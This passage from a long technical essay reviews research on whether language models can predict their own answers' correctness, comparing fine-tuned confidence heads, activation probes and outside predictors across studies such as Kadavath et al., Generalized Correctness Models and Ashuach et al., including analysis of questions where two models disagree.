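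Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested transfer to more distant subjects. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on exam questions, mathematics and trivia, then tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. For labels, they measured how often a model repeated its answer and converted that frequency into the accuracy associated with it. The models' stated confidence improved in the new fields, but less than in the ones used in training.

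They also tested a different task on the same subject, in which models had to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If training had improved a model's access to one underlying estimate, then training that improved its percentages should also have improved its choices. But training on either task did not reliably improve the other, and only training on both brought broad gains. Much of what the models learned was probably how to produce a particular kind of report.

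Reinforcement learning gives the most encouraging recent results. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7B and a 30B model on 30,000 mathematics problems to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. During training, they compared the first estimate with the share of attempts that succeeded and the second with the grade of that answer. They report results for the second estimate.

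On TriviaQA, the 30B model's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.86 and its ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.11, although training had included no trivia. Its AUROC on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The 7B model's AUROC improved less on TriviaQA, from 0.76 to 0.81, and did not improve on GPQA, though its ECE on GPQA fell from 0.42 to 0.09. Both models remained very overconfident on SimpleQA, where they answered about 5% of the questions correctly and had ECEs of 0.30 and 0.40.

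So training on mathematics can improve a model's confidence estimates on trivia, even though probes trained on trivia failed on mathematics word problems. These findings are compatible. A fixed probe works only if the same direction in the activations also predicts correctness on the new task, but a model that states its confidence after answering can use signs of doubt in its written reasoning, which look much the same in any field.

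When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two training targets, calibration on unfamiliar tasks got worse, and the 30B model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.11 to 0.26. They suggest that the confidence stated before reasoning may capture "input-level cues associated with domain, format, or difficulty". If so, general difficulty explains some of the transfer. A trained score may also follow different signals as tasks get further from the training data, a possibility that Yax and colleagues examined directly.

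### Help in the prompt

Adding relevant text to a question can raise its score. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the head gave a P(IK) of 18%. When they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though training had used no such articles. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

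Knowing which topics are hard could not explain this rise in the score, since the topic is the same in both prompts. But the article's first sentence contains the state, the hall of fame and the year, so anyone who read it would expect the model to succeed. The researchers compared the scores only with each other, not with how often the model answered correctly once it had the article, so the rise was in the right direction but may have been the wrong size.

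The experiments with hints are more informative because some of the hints were wrong or irrelevant. Kadavath and colleagues added worked solutions to GSM8K problems, whole or cut off partway. P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution, and did so more consistently for the head trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia. The wrong hints were the model's own attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, and the irrelevant hints were solutions to other problems. Wrong hints produced lower scores than correct ones but still misled the head to some extent, and irrelevant hints lowered the score.

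The change in accuracy shows how far the score should have moved. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, measured six models' accuracy on TriviaQA with different kinds of documents in the prompt. The models answered 44% to 75% of the questions correctly without a document and 82% to 91% with a correct one. When the document contained a false answer, accuracy fell to between 30% and 41%. Irrelevant documents also lowered accuracy for every model, though usually by less than false ones did.

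If wrong hints have a similar effect in mathematics, a well-calibrated P(IK) should fall when the hint is wrong. The 52B model already failed most GSM8K problems, so its P(IK) had little room to fall, but a wrong hint was no good reason for it to rise. The head evidently responded partly to the presence of something that looked like a solution. It also responded to whether the solution was right, but a competent outsider could judge that too by checking the arithmetic.

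A stricter test would train a different model on the same grades, give it the same prompts, and see whether its scores moved as much. No later study appears to have done this or to have repeated the original hint experiments on a newer trained head.

Models without confidence training still seem to handle misleading context poorly. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's stated confidence fell when a medical case lacked information, but not detectably when the case contained conflicting information. Conflicts are harder to see in the text than missing information because one has to compare the findings to notice them.

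A model's confidence can also change when the work it is judging stays the same. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models rated their confidence in partly finished solutions. On average, they gave the same partial solutions higher confidence when the prompt contained additional context than under the ordinary prompt. The paper links this to changes in how often the models check their work. Trained predictors may not share this weakness, but most of them learn from questions without added context, and software that looks things up before answering will rarely give them such questions.

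## How well outside predictors do

An outside predictor learns from grades on a model's answers, without access to the model's activations. It can be a formula that counts digits, a small network that reads the question, or another large language model. Comparing it with a probe or a fine-tuned copy of the model shows how much access to the model's internals improves prediction.

Outside predictors do well, often as well as inside ones. How much this counts against self-knowledge depends largely on whether the outside predictors saw the model's answer or only the question.

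### Counting digits and words

One of the crudest outside predictors is the simple model that Lin and colleagues compared with GPT-3's stated confidence, a logistic regression on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Besides its worse Brier scores, the regression was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.312 against 0.240 on questions with several correct answers and 0.185 against 0.106 on multiplication and division. (The study's main results give different figures for GPT-3's stated confidence on the same two sets, so these numbers are only good for comparison with the regression.)

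The training labels were success rates for question types defined by these same three features, so a lookup table could have reproduced all of them. But the test questions used operations that did not occur in training, which left the regression with only the digits and the format to predict from. GPT-3's training text contains plenty of evidence that division is harder than addition for almost anyone, so the model's advantage over the regression may come from general knowledge about arithmetic and not from knowledge about itself.

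Surface features also predict whether a model's code will be correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, while a linear probe on the model's activations before it wrote any code reached 0.881. Length doesn't explain all of the probe's performance, but a reader could notice many other things about a programming task.

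*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a richer set of features. It uses logic problems to test models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. The outside features were the length of the prompt, the depth of the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. Together with the model's token probabilities, these six features gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the activations alone gave 0.683. Adding the activations to the other features raised the AUROC by about 0.05, so the activations contained some information that the other features lacked.

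Much of that extra information was also visible in the text. The probe read the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its response, before it had stated an answer. A classifier that only counted the words in those 48 tokens did about as well. When shown a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the classifier picked the right one 76% of the time and the probe 71%. Across questions, the activations improved on the word counts by only 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.050. An outside predictor can therefore use the early words of a response to tell that an attempt is going badly.

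*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the better of two baselines. One baseline always guesses the more common outcome. The other is a text classifier that uses the words of the question and features such as its length, digits, capitalized words and subject area.

This is a sensible minimum, but it is easy to meet. A probe can meet it by detecting shared difficulty that word counts miss, such as the difficulty of an obscure name.

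### What a small text encoder picks up

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a stronger model to process the question: sBERT, a text-embedding network with 22.7 million parameters. They trained a small classifier on its embeddings to predict whether Llama 3 8B, a model about 350 times larger, would answer correctly. They assumed that sBERT can recognize the topic and the kind of question but stores too few facts for its own knowledge to help.

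They compared it with a probe on Llama's activations just before the answer. They also removed some of the cues a reader could use, by dropping certain types of question or testing on subject areas not in the training data. All the figures are AUROCs.

| Questions | Text encoder | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (facts in fixed templates) | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.58 | 0.70 |
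| Mintaka (trivia) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Mintaka, new subject areas as well | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain ("give me an explanation about…") | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On the four unaltered collections, the encoder's margin over guessing was 56% to 84% of the probe's. It did best on ParaRel, where it scored 0.83. That score would look impressive for a probe, and the encoder reached it with almost no information about Llama.

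Some of the cues come from flaws in the data. One ParaRel question is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". If Llama answers "mathematics", which is also true, it is marked wrong. A predictor can then learn to give low scores to every question about a person's field of work. Other cues reflect real differences in accuracy but have little to do with what the model knows about the particular question. Llama was right on 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions and 40% of its numerical ones, but guessing helps only with yes/no questions.

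When Seo and colleagues removed these cues, the encoder usually lost more than the probe did. On HotpotQA without comparison questions, it kept only 23% of the probe's margin over guessing. They subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treat the remainder as the contribution of self-awareness. (For the original Mintaka and HotpotQA, the remainders they print, 0.085 and 0.122, don't match their own AUROCs, which give 0.104 for both.)

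The remainder probably overstates self-awareness, because it includes everything about the question that sBERT misses. sBERT was chosen because it stores few facts, so it will miss a lot.

One result does favour the inside view. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest probabilities for the first token. This average had an AUROC of 0.73 on ParaRel's new subject areas and 0.76 on the most restricted version of Mintaka, better than the probe on both and much better than the encoder. So a measure of how settled the answer is carried over to new topics, while what the encoder had learned about topics mostly did not. But how settled an answer is also varies with general difficulty, so this result doesn't show that what made the measure useful was specific to Llama.

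### Training on wrong answers

Kapoor and colleagues also tested classifiers that used text embeddings from sBERT or OpenAI. On MMLU questions without answer options, these did about as well as the team's frozen probes on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Those probes were not hard to match, since they used only the last layer and did poorly on open-ended questions. A better probe may outperform embeddings on some tasks, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe usually did on factual questions other than trivia.

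LoRA training with a written prompt did much better than either embeddings or a frozen probe, and Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know what the model was learning. They illustrate the possibilities with a person who speaks only English and has a friend, Alice, who dabbles in many languages. The person has a spreadsheet of how often Alice makes mistakes in each language. When Alice speaks, the person could recognize the language by its sound and look up her error rate without understanding a word. Or the person could learn the languages and listen for mistakes, which takes more work but gives better predictions.

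To separate the two, they replaced each answer in the training data with a wrong option, but kept the question and the grade of the model's real answer. For example, if the model had correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia, the training example would pair the question with "Sydney" and still have the label "correct". Since every answer in this data is wrong, checking the answer doesn't help predict the label. The predictor can only learn which questions the model tends to get right.

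A predictor trained this way did surprisingly well, matching the frozen probe, but it was significantly worse than the same predictor trained on the real answers. So the spreadsheet accounts for a fair part of the ordinary predictor's skill, and the rest depends on training with the real answers. Kapoor and colleagues take this to mean that the ordinary predictor also judges whether an answer fits the question.

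The experiment separates judging the question from judging the answer, but it does not separate self-knowledge from outside knowledge. The network that reads the altered data is still an adapted copy of the tested model, so it may share that model's memory failures. The success of plain embeddings suggests that the network had little need to use those shared failures. But to find out whether a model's own states help, researchers have to replace the network that makes the prediction.

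### Another language model as the judge

Kapoor and colleagues also tested an outside predictor. They trained Mistral 7B to predict whether Llama 2 7B's answers were right, and it had a higher AUROC than Llama 2 trained on its own answers. They conclude that these estimates are probably not specific to the model that makes them. They also note that one strong model can judge the answers of many others, including commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read.

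The practical conclusion is sound, but the result is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because Mistral was given Llama 2 7B's answers. Mistral is the stronger model and can correctly answer some of the questions that Llama gets wrong, so it can detect those mistakes. Its predictions could therefore be more accurate than Llama's even if Llama has some information about which of its own answers are guesses.

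*Generalized Correctness Models* reports the comparison both with and without the answer. Several models answered MMLU questions in free responses averaging about 200 tokens, and another model graded the responses using the correct answers. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on about 10,000 of these grades to predict either its own results or another model's, and tested the predictors on about 3,500 other questions. Each table cell gives accuracy, then AUROC.

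| Model predicted | Predictor | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 69.4% / 0.728 | 73.0% / 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% / 0.703 | 75.1% / 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Itself | 73.7% / 0.730 | 76.8% / 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% / 0.737 | 76.1% / 0.790 |
| Llama 3 70B | Itself | 77.6% / 0.747 | 80.7% / 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% / 0.753 | 84.4% / 0.875 |
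| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 83.1% / 0.763 | 84.6% / 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 82.8% / 0.732 | 84.4% / 0.784 |

When the answer is shown, a stronger model usually predicts a weaker model's results better than the weaker model does. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama 3 70B's results with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. The effect is larger within Google's Gemma 3 family, where the 4-billion-parameter model predicted its own results with 68.7% accuracy and the 27-billion-parameter model predicted the smaller model's results with 83.1% accuracy.

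A model may be worse at judging its own answers than another model's. Qwen2.5-72B had an AUROC of 0.875 for Llama's answers and 0.838 for its own. Averaged over both Qwen–Llama pairs, AUROC was about 0.015 higher when the models judged each other's answers. This is probably because a model checks its own answer against the same beliefs that produced it, so it tends to rate its own mistakes as correct. A different model often has different beliefs and can catch those mistakes.

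The comparison is cleaner when the answer is hidden, because neither predictor can check it. Llama predicted its own results with 69.4% accuracy and Qwen predicted them with 69.0%, a difference of about 14 predictions on 3,500 questions. Of the two large models, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted them with 78.2%. Comparing the large models is especially fair because they have the same number of layers and equally large activations, so LoRA should work about as well on either. The researchers see no consistent advantage for self-prediction and conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness.

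However, accuracy is a crude measure here. The researchers report that Llama 3.1 8B answers about 66% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B about 72%, so a predictor that always said "correct" would be right at the same rates. The trained predictors were only one to four percentage points more accurate than this, so any difference between them would be hard to see.

The results differ slightly when measured by AUROC. Some models are better predictors than others, and some are easier to predict, so the fairest comparison is between the average of the two self-predictions in a pair and the average of the two cross-predictions. Each average then includes each predictor and each target once. With the answer hidden, the self-prediction average is higher by 0.009 for the small models and 0.013 for the large ones. The study also paired Qwen2.5-7B with the newer Qwen3-8B, where the difference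 was 0.005.

All three differences favour the model itself, but none is large enough to mean much alone. With 3,500 questions, a single AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.01. Training adds noise too. Llama's accuracy in predicting itself with the answer hidden was 69.4% in this comparison but 67.7% in another from the same study, which appears to use the same setup. The results rule out a large advantage on ordinary test questions but don't distinguish a small advantage from none.

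*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found the same parity for a different kind of self-prediction, in which models judge claims about how their own behaviour would change if the prompt were different. It trained each of two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on claims about itself and on claims about the other. Training helped considerably, but the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own. Earlier experiments on how models respond to hints in the prompt gave conflicting results about whether training a model on its own behaviour has an advantage. These experiments don't test predictions of correctness directly, but they suggest that the parity isn't limited to exam questions.

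### One predictor for eight models

An outside predictor can learn from many models at once. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It compared this predictor with copies of Qwen3-8B that were each trained on only one target model's responses.

The predictor trained on the records of all eight models did better for every model than a predictor trained on that model's record alone. Its average AUROC was 0.866 on MMLU, compared with 0.825 for the eight separate predictors, and 0.901 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.869. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the figures were 0.890 and 0.857. Both predictors are versions of Qwen3-8B, so the 0.857 does not measure how well Llama predicts itself. In the study's one case of self-prediction, Qwen3-8B trained on its own record had an AUROC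 of 0.835 for its own answers, and the version trained on all eight records reached 0.867.

Part of this advantage comes from the amount of training. Each predictor went through its data once, so the one with eight records trained on eight times as many examples. When the researchers let both train until they stopped improving, the predictor trained on Llama's record alone rose from 0.857 to 0.894, and the other rose from 0.890 to 0.912. The gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, so records of other models still helped, but only about half as much as they did after one pass.

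To find out what the predictors rely on, the researchers removed parts of their input. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU:

| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama's record | Trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and the chosen letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and the full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The letter Llama chose helps the most, because the predictor can compare that choice with its own knowledge of the subject. The full response helps further by showing how Llama explained its choice. "I believe the answer is 4" may deserve a lower score than "4", and a response can contain reasoning that the predictor can check.

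When given only the question, the predictor trained on eight models' records still did better than the one trained on Llama's record alone, scoring 0.781 against 0.735. It had no answer to check, so it must have learned something from the other seven models' records about which questions are hard for models in general. The researchers also note that the eight models' accuracies differ little in ten MMLU subjects, with standard deviations below five percentage points.

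Knowing which model gave the answer matters much less. The training prompts normally name the model. Without the name, the AUROC of the predictor that sees only the question and the answer letter fell from 0.852 to 0.847, and its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%. It still did better than the predictor trained on Llama alone. This is consistent with a predictor that mostly checks answers and recognizes hard questions, and adjusts slightly for each model's habits.

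The predictor also worked on models outside its training data. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi's own record. For Qwen3-32B, it was 0.877 against 0.876. A new dataset was harder than a new model, at least for calibration. When trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, the predictor ranked answers as well as one trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Rescaling the scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the ECE to 0.031.

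A strong model can use another model's track record without any training. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B the five graded examples most similar to each question, which raised its AUROC on Gemma 3 27B's answers from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit from such examples.

These gains let software answer more questions at the same error rate. The researchers withheld the answers with the lowest scores and measured coverage, which is how many questions the software could still answer if at most 5% of the answers it gave were wrong. The predictor trained on eight models' records allowed 10.8% more coverage than one trained on a single model's record, and 30.0% more than Llama 3 70B's own P(True). The second comparison is uneven because Llama's P(True) had no training and was barely better than guessing on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.584. For deciding when to distrust a model's answers,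 a separate predictor trained on many models' records seems better, whether or not models have self-knowledge.

### The case against self-access, and a reply

The case that access to a model's own states adds nothing is now fairly strong. When two models train on the same grades and are given only the question, they predict a model's results about equally well, even if one of them is predicting its own. An outside predictor trained on more records does better. With the question alone, one trained on eight records had an AUROC of 0.781 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.728 for Llama trained on itself. It does not need the name of the model whose results it predicts, and it works on models that were not in its training data. If models had a useful private signal, an outside predictor should have trouble matching them. The simplest explanation is that correctness predictors learn how hard questions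 are and, when given the answer, whether it looks right. The researchers call the assumption that models have special insight into their own answers "largely false" in a plain-language summary of the work for a 2026 conference.

Probes give a similar result. Ashuach and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained several probes to predict whether its answers would be graded correct. One probe used the model's own activations as it read the question, others used the activations of the other two models, and one used embeddings from a text-embedding model with 8 billion parameters. In mathematics, the outside probes did as well as the model's own. On factual questions, a model's own activations were only slightly better than the text embeddings, and for two of the three models they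 were no better than another model's activations.

Gemma seemed to have an advantage on factual questions, where its activations gave the best predictions in 7 of 9 comparisons. But its activations also predicted the other models' results well, which Ashuach and colleagues read as a sign of better representations in general. This is another reason to distrust a simple comparison between an insider and an outsider, because an insider that happens to be the stronger model will win without any self-knowledge.

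The comparison between 0.781 and 0.728 is uneven because the outside predictor started from a newer model and had eight times as much data. A fair comparison would train Llama on the same eight records and test whether it predicts its own correctness better than an outside predictor with the same training does.

Ashuach and colleagues raise a more basic objection about agreement between models. If Gemma's activations contain a private signal about Gemma, that signal also helps to predict Llama's results, because the two models usually succeed or fail together. The outside probe's success in predicting Llama's results would then come from Gemma's self-knowledge. We should therefore expect the two probes to perform equally well, whether or not Llama's activations contain a private signal of their own.

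A useful signal can also be hard to detect because it barely changes the overall AUROC. In the earlier example with 100 questions, a useful signal about model A raised the overall AUROC by only 0.009. The average advantages of self-prediction in *Generalized Correctness Models*, 0.005 to 0.013, are about the same size. That may be a coincidence, and real predictors are much less accurate than the ones in the example. But a study that finds no clear difference across all questions could easily have missed such a signal. Ashuach and colleagues therefore rescored the same trained probes on only the questions where the two models' results differed.

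## Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong

When exactly one of two models answers a question correctly, the general difficulty of the question is almost no guide to which one it was. A simple formula used in exam design, the Rasch model, shows why. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and each model an ability θ, and sets the odds of a right answer at $e^{\theta-b}$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the chances that models A and B are right. If only one of them is right, the odds that it is A are

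$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}=\frac{e^{\theta_A-b}}{e^{\theta_B-b}}=e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}.$$

Difficulty cancels out of the formula for questions that only one of the two models gets right. If A's ability is one unit higher than B's, A is right on 73% of these questions, whether they are easy or hard, so ranking them by difficulty predicts which model is right with an AUROC of only 0.5. Real models don't follow the formula exactly. One model may lose less accuracy than the other as questions get harder, and then difficulty does help predict which is right, but any reader of the question could use it.

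A track record can help with disputed questions too, so the test still has to compare networks trained on the same grades.

### Two models trained on different text

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measured anything besides question difficulty, using questions that only one of two models answered correctly. The models, A and B, had the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of that dataset mixed with a larger, lower-quality collection of web text. The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict whether it would answer TriviaQA questions correctly. In the test set, only A was right on 650 questions, and only B was right on 826.

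| Disputed questions | Mean score from A's head | Mean score from B's head |
|---|---|---|
| A right, B wrong (650) | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B right, A wrong (826) | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher scores, on average, to the group of questions that its own model got right. If the heads had measured the same difficulty, both would have scored the same group higher. The differences between groups were small, at 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B, and the average score was below 0.5 even for questions that the model got right.

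This result is evidence against the idea that the heads predicted only how hard a question is for both models, but it doesn't show that they used their models' current states. Each head was trained on its own model's grades, so the heads could have produced the same pattern by learning which kinds of questions each model usually gets right.

The researchers' other experiment separates the network from the grades. They trained four predictors, starting from each model and using each model's record. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA:

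| Starting network | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Predictions of B's correctness were 0.026 better when training started from B rather than A, but the starting network made no difference to predictions of A's correctness. The Brier scores show the same pattern. Kadavath and colleagues report similar results on the disputed questions alone, without giving figures, and call the outcome mixed but encouraging.

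The null result for A is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it looks, because B may just be the better network for this task. Suppose starting from B adds 0.013 whatever the target, and starting from the target model also adds 0.013. The two effects cancel when the target is A and add up to 0.026 when it is B, which matches the table. Any two differences can be split this way, so the match is not evidence for this explanation. The fairest single figure from the experiment is still the average advantage of starting from the target model, which is 0.013, about the same as the largest advantage in *Generalized Correctness Models*. The experiment used only one pair of models and has no error bars, so this advantage could still be noise.

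### Probes scored only on disputed questions

Ashuach and colleagues based their main test on questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong, which they call the disagreement subset. To predict Llama's results, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations and another on Gemma's. Both probes learned from Llama's grades on all the training questions, so both could learn which kinds of questions Llama tends to get right. The researchers then scored the probes only on the test questions where Llama's and Gemma's results differed.

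The probes were not trained on disputed questions alone, because Llama is right on those questions exactly when Gemma is wrong. A probe trained only on them could predict Llama's success from Gemma's activations by learning to predict Gemma's success and reversing the answer.

The probes read the activations at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer and at the final one. Most were logistic regressions, and small neural networks gave similar results. The factual questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The models answered the HotpotQA questions without the paragraphs that normally come with them. The mathematics problems came from MATH and from GSM1K, a set of school problems.

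Any two of the three models disagreed on about 800 to 970 of the 4,000 Mintaka questions, and on 1,588 to 2,320 of the 10,000 questions in each of the other factual sets. They disagreed on 2,500 to 3,000 of the 10,000 MATH problems, but only 142 to 216 of the 1,000 GSM1K problems.

The researchers also ran a version with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as both a target and an additional outsider. Across all factual questions, Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe by about 0.02 in AUROC. For the other three models, the difference was between −0.014 and +0.002. The table gives the same difference on disputed questions, averaged over layers. An asterisk marks differences the researchers found statistically significant.

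| Model predicted | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.023 | +0.034* | +0.025* | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.032* | +0.018* | +0.020* | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015* | +0.015* | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022* | +0.015* | −0.009 |

For the three smaller models, each model's own probe does better in all nine factual comparisons, and seven of the differences are significant. All nine were significant before the 32B model was added to the outsiders. In mathematics, the model's own probe has no advantage.

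Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}.$$

On TriviaQA, Gemma's own probe scored 0.034 higher than the outside probe, or 6.8% higher, so the two must have scored about 0.53 and 0.50. The nine differences average only 0.022.

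The same calculation gives the three models' own probes AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on disputed factual questions, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. So even a probe that reads the model's own activations barely predicts which of the two models will be right on a disputed question.

Averaging over layers hides some of the signal because early layers contribute little. When the researchers compared the best layers, the nine factual differences averaged 0.046, with a high of 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA. The models' own probes then scored about 0.53 to 0.59. Qwen3-32B's advantage was significant on both TriviaQA and HotpotQA according to the text, but the results table marks only HotpotQA as significant.

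### Facts and mathematics

The advantage on factual questions is absent in the early layers, becomes reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and grows towards the end. Ashuach and colleagues link this to the retrieval of stored facts, which earlier research places in the middle layers. Early layers mostly represent the wording of the question, which is the same for every model, while the information a model retrieves about an obscure person depends on its training.

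By the last layers, the model is also turning the activations at the end of the question into the first token of the answer. The private signal could therefore be the beginning of the answer, and a probe could pick it up without finding any representation of being right or wrong. Singh and colleagues make the related point that a model predicting its own behaviour may compute the response it would give and base its prediction on that response. They also note that recognizing the sentiment of a text requires reading a model's internal states, but nobody calls this introspection.

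Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses A, B, and C". Probes on the target model's activations for these sentences kept 54% of the original probes' margin over guessing on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MATH. On GSM1K, they did no better than guessing, since you can't tell from words such as "savings account" how many steps a problem takes.

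Most of the ordinary signal therefore seems to be the model's familiarity with whatever the question mentions. Some names will be familiar to one model and not to another, so it is still unclear how much of this signal is private to each model.

The researchers conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. Another explanation is timing. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens, so the probe read the activations just before the answer. In mathematics, they could write up to 2,048 tokens, and the mistake that decides the result may come hundreds of tokens after the question. The activations at the end of the question could not reflect a mistake that depends on later steps. To separate the two explanations, one could test arithmetic problems that the model answers immediately and factual questions that it reasons about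 at length.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) provides some evidence against the timing explanation. In a preregistered test on new problems, adding summary features of a model's internal activity during reasoning did not detectably improve a predictor that uses problem difficulty. A search over windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens found no window where the features helped. An early signal that seemed successful in previous work did no better than chance when comparing attempts at the same problem. However, summary features may miss information that a probe on the full activations could use.

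The measurements of Lugoloobi and colleagues are compatible with the null result of Ashuach and colleagues, although their conclusion seems to contradict it. They report that activations before the answer encode a difficulty specific to the model, including in mathematics. On competition problems, their probes predicted the failures of gpt-oss-20b better than the students' difficulty ratings did, and the more the model reasoned, the less its predicted difficulty resembled the students'. However, the study compared the model with people and did not test whether another model's activations would have predicted the failures equally well. A problem that is hard for students and easy for one language model may be easy for most language models.

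### Is the outside probe a fair rival?

Testing only on disputed questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, as the example with 100 questions showed. If Gemma's activations reflect whether Gemma will succeed, a probe trained on them to predict Llama's results will use that information. On disputed questions, Llama fails when Gemma succeeds and succeeds when Gemma fails, so using that information makes the probe's predictions worse.

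The gap can therefore appear even if the model being predicted has no private signal. Suppose that Gemma has one and Llama has none. Gemma's own probe will beat Llama's at predicting Gemma. Llama's own probe will score 0.5 at predicting Llama on disputed questions, but Gemma's probe will score below 0.5, because its signal tracks Gemma's correctness, which is the opposite of Llama's on these questions. Both gaps are positive, so a positive gap for every model does not show that every model has private knowledge.

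For Llama on TriviaQA and Gemma on HotpotQA, the models' own probes averaged about 0.50 and the best outside probes slightly less, so those two gaps could come entirely from misleading signals in the outside models. In the other seven cases, the models' own probes averaged between about 0.52 and 0.57, which suggests a real but faint signal. The embedding model would be a cleaner comparison because it answers no questions, so its probe can't pick up its own successes instead of Llama's. The table compares each model with the best of the other answering models.

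Disputed questions differ from ordinary ones, and Ashuach and colleagues also consider whether this shift might favor a model's own probe for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. They argue that such a shift should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but outside probes get much worse while the models' own probes keep a consistent advantage.

This reply is weaker than it sounds. Both kinds of probe lose roughly 0.2 in AUROC, and the outside probe loses at most about 0.03 more where the published figures allow a calculation. We would also expect some extra loss if its own model's signal misled the outside probe. The reply makes a general distribution shift a less likely explanation, but it doesn't address the possibility of a misleading signal.

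There are also statistical reasons for some caution. The researchers tested significance across ten rounds of cross-validation. Any two rounds share most of their training data, so such tests tend to overstate confidence. The nine factual comparisons aren't independent either, because predicting Llama against Gemma and predicting Gemma against Llama use the same disputed questions with the grades reversed. However, the researchers compared each model with the best of several outsiders, which puts the model's own probe at a disadvantage.

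GSM1K is too small to support much of a conclusion. At the best layers, outside probes beat the three smaller models' own probes by 0.09 to 0.15 AUROC. But with fewer than 220 questions, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 or more, and choosing the best layers and the best outside probe makes extreme results more likely.

### Borderline questions and chance

Either model could have got many of the disputed questions right or wrong. Ashuach and colleagues give this as the reason all the probes do so badly on them.

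*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) suggests how much of the disagreement between models may be due to chance. It ran a set of models twice on the same 294 questions without changing anything, and 5.37% of the 4,116 results differed between runs. If two models each changed independently on 5.37% of questions, about 10% of all questions would move into or out of the group that only one model gets right, half in each direction. If that group started with 20% of the questions, about a quarter of them would no longer be in it after a second run.

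That estimate applies only loosely here, because Ashuach and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removes most of this kind of variation. But when two answers are almost equally probable, the choice between them is still somewhat arbitrary, and a small change in wording could reverse it.

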